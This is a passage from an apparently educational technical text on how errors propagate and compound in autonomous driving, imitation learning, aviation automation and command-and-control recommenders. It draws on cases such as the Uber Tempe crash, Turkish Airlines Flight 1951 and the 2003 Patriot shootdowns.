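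Even when a label lasted for a moment, the prediction was wrong, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. The correct label would not have fixed this immediately, because the software assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their movement, and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. Yet Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training included such cases.

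The delay turned an easy stop into an emergency stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. The required braking rose to about 4.2 at 2.5 seconds before impact and about 8.4 at 1.2 seconds, which exceeded the software's limit of 7. The required braking rates are calculated from the recorded speeds and assume that the brakes respond at once.

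Uber had chosen that limit and the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If an emergency needed harder braking than the limits allowed, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but it did not alert her when the wait began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, leaving further action to the operator, instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

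The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

### Which change would have prevented the crash

Keeping the woman's track history would have been the earliest remedy, since her successive positions led towards the car's lane. It might not have been enough on its own, because the goal attached to each wrong label also biased her predicted path towards following the lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to treat mid-block crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians.

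Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and avoided the collision by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, the newer software also recognised her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the retained history contributed.

Removing the one-second delay would probably have helped less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit at 50 km/h or more if it had started braking as soon as the software detected the emergency. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to a little under 40 km/h.

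The single remedy with the strongest evidence is the Volvo's own emergency brake, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The braking system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, usually because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours the brake. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

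The emergency brake could have worked because it used its own detection instead of Uber's changing labels. It also needed much less information than Uber's planner, because it only had to establish that something was on a collision path and didn't have to predict how everyone on the road would move.

### Barriers and their costs

A designer can try to stop an error where it passes to the next module, or add a separate system that acts when the main chain fails.

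The most direct way to avoid losing information is for each module to pass its uncertainty to the next. At Tempe, a tracker could have kept a single motion history with several possible labels, instead of starting a new one whenever the most likely label changed. The predictor could then have calculated a path for each label. But ten objects with three possible labels each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, so most planners have to discard unlikely ones, and they can discard the one that matters. The probabilities also have to be well calibrated, and a planner that brakes for every small risk may hardly move.

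Plausibility checks compare a module's output with physical limits or with its own recent output. Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay still, while new measurements placed her farther across the road. One check could have compared each predicted position with the next measured one and flagged the mismatch. Another could have counted how often the software changed its label for her. These checks take little computation, but they can reject true reports of unusual events. A rule that discards sudden appearances as sensor noise would also discard a child who runs out from behind a van.

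A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system's outputs or internal signals look unreliable. It may check for disagreement between sensors, late messages, or images unlike those in the training data. The alarm threshold is hard to set. At ten frames per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of frames produces one every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes many false ones but delays the response to real ones. Uber's one-second wait caused a similar delay, during which the car travelled nearly 19 metres.

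Uber later shortened the wait in stages and then removed it. According to the NTSB, the company reported no resulting increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed a car needs less distance to stop and has more time to confirm a hazard, so the result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash.

The Simplex design, a pattern from control engineering, puts a simple controller alongside a complex one. The complex controller normally drives. A switch monitors the state of the car and hands over to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, the handover must happen while the distance is still at least

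v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and b the braking the car can achieve. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 20 metres. In the earlier example of the pedestrian missed for 1.1 seconds, a simple channel with its own sensor would have started to brake 20 metres away and stopped in time, provided that it detected her.

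Simplex depends on its switch knowing when to hand control to the simple controller, and this is its weak point in a perception chain. The simple controller can be short enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, but the switch still needs to know where the obstacle is. If it gets this information from the main detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the main controller won't react and the switch won't hand over control. A second sensor helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The switch also needs to decide which objects could enter the car's path. If it counts everyone standing near the kerb, the car will brake constantly on a busy street.

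Adding a second channel can also create new faults. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for ranking commands from both systems. Uber therefore disabled Volvo's system, which left the operator as the only backup. The companies could solve these problems. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority.

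All of these barriers ultimately depend on the car having something safe to do after a fault. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but may be dangerous in a motorway lane. The robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco power cut blocked each other. Sudden braking also puts the vehicle behind at risk. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with test cars in automated mode, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Those totals include ordinary traffic collisions, so they don't measure how much unnecessary braking contributed, but they help explain why a developer would worry about false alarms.

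### Networks without separate modules

An end-to-end network, such as Tesla's single network from camera to steering, can lose less information between its parts because they exchange long lists of numbers instead of a single label per object. Training also adjusts the earlier layers to reduce the error in the final plan, so it favors features that matter to the plan over those that only improve a detection score.

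Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Perception in Plan*, however, that most end-to-end driving networks still perform perception first and planning second. They argue that training both parts together is not enough to make perception serve the plan. Their network, VeteranAD, starts with a set of typical trajectories and looks for lanes, vehicles and other features along each one, so perception concentrates on places the car might go. It then adjusts the trajectory point by point, gathering new information at each step.

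VeteranAD was still far from reliable. It successfully completed 33.85% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The best of the other networks in the comparison completed 35.01%. Despite joint training, these networks still failed most of the routes as of 2025. The comparison included no conventional modular system, so it cannot show which approach drives better.

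*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for prediction errors inside trained driving models. The study covered one model that imitated recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, a published model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. None had a separate prediction module whose output the researchers could read.

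The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If a probe is more accurate when trained on the internal values than on the raw input, the network has probably computed something useful about the vehicle's future position. They trained other probes to predict the car's own planned path in the same way.

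In simulated collisions, the first two models detected the danger late. Their internal signal for the area near the car became clearly stronger only in the last ten steps (one second) before impact, usually too late to avoid the crash. The evidence is firmer for the imitation model, because the model trained by trial and error had few collisions to analyse. The analysis also included only cases that ended in a crash, so it cannot show how often the models detected a danger early and avoided it.

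To test whether predictions affected plans, Jeon and colleagues changed the networks' internal values directly. They took the direction that a probe associated with a certain future position and added it to the network's representation of another vehicle. Some tests put that vehicle's future position in the car's path, and others replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The decoded plan changed in a little over 60% of cases for each model: 36 of 59 for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

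This is good evidence that an internal prediction error can affect the plan in a network without explicit modules. The evidence that correcting an error restores a good plan is weaker, because only 16, 5 and 13 of the cases tested such corrections. The researchers also read the new plans through probes instead of having the car drive them, and each square was 12.5 metres wide, so the method could miss small but important changes. In some cases, the plan stayed close to the right path despite a poor prediction, so an error inside a network does not always disrupt the plan.

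The three models also received vehicle positions and maps as input rather than camera images, so the study covers the path from prediction to planning but not the earlier step from images to prediction. A full camera-to-steering network may behave differently, but its design does not guarantee that an early mistake will stay harmless.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation. The models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier. More training data reduced the effect. The models had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a guide to where to drive, which works well in the recordings, where there is almost always other traffic. Testing each module separately would probably not have revealed this dependence.

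End-to-end networks remove the crude labels that contributed so much to the Tempe crash, but they also remove a convenient place to check for errors. An engineer can read an object list and notice that a pedestrian has been labeled a vehicle, but finding the same mistake in a network's internal values requires a probe that may itself be inaccurate. Waymo trains its components jointly but also has them output explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each trajectory. This keeps some of the advantages of both approaches. The separate layer can catch a dangerous plan even if no one can explain how the network produced it, but only if the layer has reliable information about what is on the road.

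## How feedback makes errors grow or shrink

When a driving system steers the car, the car's new position determines what its cameras record next. A feedback loop like this exists wherever a system's output changes the world and the world supplies the system's next input. An error that would otherwise pass down the chain once then affects later inputs too, and the system may correct its effects or add to them.

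### A small error, repeated

Suppose a lane detector is slightly wrong, so that a car drifts 0.1 metres sideways at every step. If e(t) is the car's distance from its intended line after t steps, then

e(t+1) = a × e(t) + 0.1

The number a is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, after the rest of the system has responded. If the controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, a is 0.8. If nothing responds to the deviation, a is 1. If each deviation leads to a larger one, a is above 1, which could happen if the lane detector was trained almost entirely on images taken near the middle of the lane and became less accurate towards the edge.

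The table gives the deviation in metres for a car that starts exactly on its line.

| Steps | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 116 |

With a = 0.8, the deviation settles at 0.5 metres, where each step removes a fifth of it (0.1 metres) and adds 0.1 metres. For any a other than 1, the deviation after T steps is 0.1 × (1 − aᵀ) / (1 − a).

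The added error is 0.1 metres per step in all three columns, so a test that measured only this error would give the three cars the same score. When a is above 1, a better detector delays the growth in deviation but doesn't stop it. With a = 1.1, halving the added error to 0.05 metres delays any given deviation by only about seven steps, and the car is still 58 metres off after 50 steps. Lowering a from 1.1 to 1 while keeping the added error at 0.1 metres reduces the deviation after 50 steps from 116 metres to 5.

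A real car would leave the road long before it was 116 metres off course, and the value of *a* varies within a real loop. The recursion is still useful because it separates the error that enters at each step from how much the loop then amplifies or reduces it.

### Feedback also corrects errors

Engineers add feedback to machines because it usually makes errors shrink. A car that replayed a stored list of steering commands would have no feedback from its position, and every gust of wind would push it a little farther from its lane (the a = 1 column). A driver or a lane-keeping system watches the lane and steers back (the a = 0.8 column). Feedback also helps perception, because a detector that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres has many more chances to detect her as the car approaches. A test on recorded data can therefore overstate the harm of an error that the moving system would have corrected.

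How well feedback corrects an error depends on how old the measurement is. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the right of its line, and at each step a controller steers it back by half the measured deviation. With fresh measurements, the deviation falls to 0.5 metres, then 0.25, and soon almost disappears. If the only change is that each measurement is three steps old, the controller keeps steering left after the car has reached the line. The car swings 1.25 metres to the left, then 1.5 metres to the right, and the swings keep growing.

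Feedback also cannot remove an error in the measurement it relies on. If the lane detector places the middle of the lane 0.3 metres too far to the left, a good controller will steadily hold the car 0.3 metres left of the true middle.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The accident shows how two automatic controllers can worsen the effects of one false reading, although the aircraft's automation contained no machine learning. The Dutch Safety Board published its findings in *Crashed during approach* (2010).

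The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by reflecting radio waves off the ground. At about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used that reading, so it switched to the mode for the last moments of a landing and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot in use relied on the right altimeter, which was working, so it kept following the glide path, a radio signal that leads down to the runway.

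With its engines idling, the aircraft slowed. A slower wing produces less lift, so the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path. This increased drag and slowed the aircraft further, so the autopilot raised the nose again. The autothrottle would normally have added thrust when the speed fell below its target, but in landing mode it no longer controlled speed. The false reading stayed at −8 feet while the loss of speed grew.

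The autopilot corrected errors the whole time and kept the aircraft on the right path, but the aircraft lost speed as a result, and the crew did not notice until the stall warning at about 460 feet. Air traffic control had brought them onto the final approach close to the runway, so they had to descend to the glide path from above. Idle thrust is normal during such a descent, which hid the change of mode. The Board also found that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the approach was not yet stable.

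The autothrottle made things worse again during the recovery. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft had already stalled at about 350 feet.

The same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings. Both times, the crew disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely, so a person who noticed in time could still break the feedback loop.

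### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

A learned policy is a trained rule that chooses an action for each situation. Developers often train one by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they train the policy to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation. The expert's actions determine which situations occur during training, but the policy's own actions determine them in use. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this difference leads to compounding errors, and that the resulting bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

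Suppose a task lasts T steps, and we count the steps the car spends out of its lane. In situations that the expert meets, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings never covered, and it stays out of its lane for every remaining step.

The probability that the first mistake occurs at a given step is at most ε. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on down to 1. The expected cost is therefore at most

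ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to about 5 steps out of the lane. With T = 200 it is about 20, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of steps out of the lane. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

In the general theorem, ε is an average over all steps. In the worst case, the mistakes are concentrated at the start, which roughly doubles the total, so the policy's cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². In the recursion with a = 1, the deviation grows linearly, so its sum over all steps also grows with the square of the number of steps.

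Some tasks have costs that grow this way, so no better bound is possible from ε alone. But this is a worst case, and a policy that usually recovers from its mistakes will do much better. Once εT exceeds 1, the bound is useless because the cost can never be more than T.

### DAgger

A human driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so recordings of her driving contain few examples of how to steer away from it. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects these examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as behaviour cloning with an interactive data collection loop.

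The expert first drives, and the developers train a policy on the recording. The policy then drives, and for each situation it reaches, the expert states what she would have done. The developers add these answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that performs best on validation data. In the early rounds, the expert may take the controls part of the time, because a poor first policy can reach situations that later policies never will.

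To see why this helps, let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare a run in which the expert drives throughout with one in which the policy drives only the first step, then with one in which it drives the first two, and so on. Each additional step under the policy adds at most u times the probability of a mistake. Over T steps the extra cost is at most

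u × T × ε

If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, then with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the extra cost is at most 0.3.

The ε in this formula is the error rate in situations the policy reaches, whereas behaviour cloning measures ε in situations the expert reaches. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected during training, plus a small constant. This error may be higher than behaviour cloning's ε, because the same policy has to handle both ordinary driving and recoveries.

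The guarantee also assumes that the penalty for each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the expert is available to label whatever situations the policy reaches. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The training loss must be strongly convex, which ensures a single best solution but is generally not true of deep neural networks. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is about as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

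Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. On a public road, an unfinished policy would control a real car during DAgger's first rounds, so developers have a strong reason to run those rounds in simulation.

### When the penalty for long tasks disappears

For over a decade, the εT² bound was a standard reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the penalty for long tasks under certain conditions.

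This analysis covers whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a run. If it never departs, its run is identical to the expert's and it loses no reward. If it does depart, it loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. The expected loss is therefore at most R × ρ.

Since ρ can be as large as εT, and R is T when each step can earn up to 1, this reproduces the old εT² bound. The improvement comes from how ρ depends on the data. Many developers train policies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Adding up this loss over a run measures how well the policy predicts the whole run. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's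 loss is at most

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The length T can still have an effect through R or |Π|. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T. If the learner trains a separate policy with its own parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with T too. The table shows how many demonstrations the learner then needs for a given accuracy.

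| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | Does not grow with T | Grows with T |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | Grows with T | Grows with T² |

If the expert sometimes chooses at random between actions, the number can grow with T² even with shared parameters.

Most practical policies share parameters across steps. For these, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on behaviour cloning in every problem, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. They accept that interaction may help in practice, but argue that current theory is too coarse to explain when. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

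The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. This is doubtful for a car. A human driver may slow down because she hears a siren, and a policy that receives only camera images cannot copy this.

### When errors grow exponentially

Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly. If every small difference counts as a departure, ρ is 1 and the bound above is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied this case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* and reached a much more pessimistic result.

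Some systems are stable in a strong sense: small disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when nothing acts on the system and when an expert controls it. Suppose the expert is also smooth, meaning that it acts similarly in similar situations, and does not act at random. Even then, there are problems in which any smooth, non-random imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the recursion, a is below 1 for the system alone and with the expert, but above 1 with the imitator.

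The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates the expert closely enough to do well on the demonstrations destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then grow.

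Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be difficult in this way. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Sending no control signal gave larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and this approach eventually outperformed every learned policy.

The result proves that such systems exist, not that most robots behave like this. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but it did not get worse over longer tasks. The exponential growth can disappear if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations, or if the policy is more complex, for example because it chooses several actions at once or uses randomness that varies with the situation. But in some problems where the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent exponential growth.

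### Measurements from 2026

Action chunking, a common technique in robotics, seems to contradict the case for feedback. The policy uses a single observation to predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out all or part of it before looking again. The robot gets less feedback, yet it usually performs better than one that chooses a new action at every step. One common explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer opportunities to compound.

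Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They took a policy trained to predict 20 actions at a time and had it make a new decision at every step, using an observation several steps old. With suitable delays, this policy succeeded at least as often as the chunking one, although it made just as many decisions as an ordinary policy. Making fewer decisions therefore cannot be the main reason chunking works on these tasks.

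Part of the reason is that the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react. Lazzati and colleagues also conclude that older observations reduce compounding error. An old observation does not yet show the effects of the policy's latest mistakes, so the policy cannot respond badly to them. Delay can therefore help when a policy responds poorly to its own deviations. In the steering example, the controller responded well to fresh measurements, so old ones made the car swing more and more widely. Easier prediction and reduced compounding error did not explain every result, and the researchers found that combining predictions made from observations of different ages helped further.

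Some theories of chunking assume that small errors shrink on their own while a robot carries out a chunk of planned actions. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At thousands of moments in each task, he added a small error to one action, let the robot continue with its remaining actions, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. He called a moment unstable if the difference between the runs was growing fast enough to double over 24 steps, stable if it was shrinking fast enough to halve over the same period, and unresolved if the change was slower or too uncertain to classify.

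Between 3% and 31% of the moments were unstable, depending on the task and on whose actions the robot was following. At most 5.5% were stable, and the rest were unresolved. The median growth rates correspond to a value of a between about 1.006 and 1.026 per step, so the typical error grew slowly. Most of the growth came early. In an object-lifting task, 21% of the moments in the demonstrations were unstable over 24 steps, but 70% were unstable over the first eight. The recursion with a fixed a would not reproduce this levelling off.

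Goyal then let the policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. This often stopped the clear growth but almost never turned it into clear shrinkage. Feedback from a policy trained only on good demonstrations thus corrected errors only weakly, and he suggests training policies explicitly on disturbed situations and how to recover from them. The study is a single-author preprint covering only simulations. It measures how errors grow, which does not directly determine whether the robot completes its task.

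Loops can also exist entirely inside a planner. Some planners use a learned model to predict the result of an action, then feed that prediction back into the model to predict the result of the next action. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, write the error of such a sequence as

δ(t) = J(t) × δ(t−1) + r(t) + ε(t)

This has the same form as the recursion for the car, with the matrix J(t) in place of a. The new error at each step is ε(t), and the remainder r(t) appears because the model is not exactly linear.

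Zhang and colleagues built a model called SALT, in which r(t) is always zero, and trained it on sequences of its own predictions. In four simulated environments, its one-step errors were 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as those of an existing model, LeWM. Yet planning succeeded in an average of 92.7% of attempts with SALT, compared with 82.7% with LeWM. The success rates differed most in the environment where a robot arm moves a cube, at 94.0% with SALT and 67.3% with LeWM.

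This is good evidence that the model with the better one-step score can be worse for planning, but it is less clear that slower error growth is the reason. The main measurements of growth come from a task in which a tool pushes a T-shaped block. Over 20 steps, prediction error grew by a factor of 6.3 with SALT and 12.8 with LeWM, but the success rates were almost the same, at 88.0% and 87.3%. In the cube environment, the two models had similar multi-step errors over much of the range, despite the large difference in success. The main comparison also used only one trained model of each type per environment.

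Training each model on its own predictions raised SALT's average success from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered LeWM's from 82.7% to 77.8%.

### Fast and slow loops

The loops described so far act within seconds. In a control loop, the next measurement arrives a fraction of a second after the vehicle or robot moves. A person usually has little time to intervene, so the correction has to come from the controller or a separate safety system.

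A slower loop arises when a system influences what it observes next. A camera can turn towards one ship instead of another, and a command-and-control recommender may propose where to send a patrol aircraft. Suppose two stretches of coast each have two drifting boats a day. After a trial period with equal patrols, crews have found 15 boats on the northern stretch and 13 on the southern one, a difference due to chance. The software then sends the only aircraft to whichever stretch has more boats on record. After 30 more days, the record contains 75 boats in the north and 13 in the south, so the north appears almost six times as busy.

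Every new report in this example is accurate, but the comparison between the two stretches is wrong. Ordinary feedback corrects an error by measuring it, and the loop cannot do that here because the system's own choice has left the south unobserved. Sending a fixed share of patrols to the less favoured stretch would restore the measurement, though it would mean making some flights that the software ranks lower.

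Retraining creates a loop that takes weeks or months. Suppose developers let a detector label new recordings and train the next version on those labels. Any pedestrian the old version missed is labeled as background in the new training data. If each new version repeats all of these misses and adds one percentage point of its own, a miss rate of 2% grows to 12% after ten rounds. If human annotators restore a fifth of the missing pedestrians in each round, the miss rate follows the same recursion as the car with a = 0.8 and settles at 5%.

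Retraining loops can also run through other companies' systems. Sculley and colleagues, the Google engineers who described correction cascades, give the example of two investment firms whose prediction models affect each other through the stock market. A fault in one model changes its firm's trades, which change the prices the other model learns from. Neither firm would find this loop by examining its own software.

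DAgger also retrains a system on data that its own behaviour produced, but an expert labels that data, so each round brings in information about what the policy did wrong. A detector that labels its own training data receives no such information. If it also labels the test data, its score can stay close to perfect while it misses more and more pedestrians. The developers would notice the decline only if the test labels came from people or from a sensor that does not share the detector's mistakes.

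## Command-and-control recommenders: from a shared picture to a ranked option

### What goes in and what comes out

A command-and-control recommender starts from the tracks on the shared picture. It also needs records of what crews have already checked, a list of available boats, aircraft and crews, and the constraints on their use, such as the fuel a boat must keep to return to port. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools in a 2025 US Air Force experiment took account of risk, fuel, time limits, force mix and routes.

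The software generates options, discards those that break a constraint and scores the rest. A simple score for sending a boat to a vessel might multiply the probability that the vessel exists by the urgency of its situation. A fuller score would also subtract a penalty for the trip. The person in charge typically sees the few highest-scoring options, with arrival times and perhaps a short reason for each. A high score could come from a certain but moderately urgent case or from a doubtful but very urgent one, and the list may not show which.

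An optimiser is a program that searches for the option that scores highest under a formula and constraints written by its developers. The same input normally produces the same ranking, and an engineer can check the arithmetic. But an optimiser can't use a fact that isn't in its formula. If the developers left out cloud cover, it will rank an aircraft with an infrared camera as highly on an overcast day as on a clear one.

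A language-model tool takes a text description of the situation and writes a plan. It can use a remark such as "the harbour entrance is too rough for small boats" even if no developer planned for it. It can also include a boat that does not exist, overlook a fuel limit or produce a different plan on the second attempt. Developers can also have a language model turn written documents into numbers that an optimiser uses to rank the options. If the language model misreads a fuel limit, the optimiser receives a wrong number in a valid format.

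Both kinds of tool depend on the tracks they receive.

### A correct ranking of a false picture

Suppose a coastguard has two patrol boats, and its shared picture shows three vessels in trouble: A, B and C. Vessel C does not exist; its entry began as a stray radar echo. The recommender scores each vessel by multiplying the probability that it exists by its urgency.

| Vessel | Reported situation | Probability that it exists | Urgency (0 to 10) | Score |
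|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fishing boat with a dead engine | 0.95 | 6 | 5.7 |
| B | Small open boat adrift | 0.80 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | Yacht drifting towards rocks | 0.90 | 8 | 7.2 |

Each patrol boat can attend one vessel. Sending the boats to A and C scores 12.9, to B and C 11.2, and to A and B 9.7. The recommender ranks A and C first, and the duty officer accepts that option.

That ranking is correct for the picture the recommender received. With the true probabilities (1 for A and B, 0 for C), the pair A and B would score 11, A and C 6, and B and C 5, so the option ranked last was the best. An engineer who replayed the recorded inputs would find no fault in the recommender.

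The ghost then affects the next decision. One crew starts towing A to port, which takes two hours. The other searches around C for an hour and finds nothing. If such a search would find a real yacht nine times out of ten, the probability that C exists falls from 0.90 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or 0.47, and its score falls to 3.8. The aircraft that reported B has gone home. If the software halves a track's probability for each hour without a new observation, B's score is now 2.0, so the recommender keeps the boat at C. C's score (0.7) falls below B's (1.0) only after a second empty search.

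By then B's record is two hours old. If B drifts at 2 knots in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within 7.4 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 172 square kilometres. After one hour the area was about 43 square kilometres.

Halving the probability is a convenient way to clear old tracks from a screen, but it treats a lack of observation as evidence that the vessel is gone. B still existed, and its crew were probably in more danger than before. A better rule would keep the probability the same and enlarge the area in which B might be. This is the same kind of loop that kept the patrol aircraft returning to one stretch of coast, because the software's choice determined which vessel went unobserved.

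The recommender could also have shown how much its first ranking depended on C's probability. C deserved a boat only if that probability was above 0.5, since 8 × 0.5 equals B's score of 4.0. An officer who knew this could have tried to reach C by radio, or pointed a coastal camera at it, before sending anyone.

### One source counted several times

The ghost's probability of 0.90 could easily have come from a single echo. Suppose 12% of such echoes in this area come from real vessels, and a report is four times as likely if there is a vessel as if there isn't. The prior odds are 12 to 88, or 0.136. One report raises the odds to 0.55, which is a probability of 35%.

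But the radar's owner also sends its data to the port and the navy, and each of the three forwards a report to the coastguard. If the fusion software treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times. The odds rise to 8.7, a probability of 90%. With the correct probability of 35%, C's score would be 2.8, and the recommender would send the boats to A and B.

The same arithmetic was right for the camera and radar that together raised the probability of a pedestrian to 89%, because those two sensors erred independently. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) notes that presenting the same input repeatedly to a system based on Bayesian inference may reinforce that input's importance. A recommender can contribute to this repetition. If the coastguard shares its list of priorities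 and the navy enters vessel C in its own records, C can return as a fourth report and raise the probability to 97%.

The duty officer can't easily tell when reports from three organisations repeat a single observation, because they look like confirmation. The usual remedy is to label every report with the original sensor and time, so that the fusion software counts each observation once. In a system of systems, this works only if the owner of every system preserves those labels. When labels are missing, the software can allow for overlap between reports, but it then gives too little weight to those that really are independent.

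A shared picture can also attach accurate data to the wrong object. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after several crew members wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes one possible reason. The ship's combat system may have automatically given the airliner's track a new number and matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. Or they may have mistaken falling distance values for altitude.

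### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and launches interceptors, with or without an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. One shootdown began with a misclassified aircraft and the other with a false track.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

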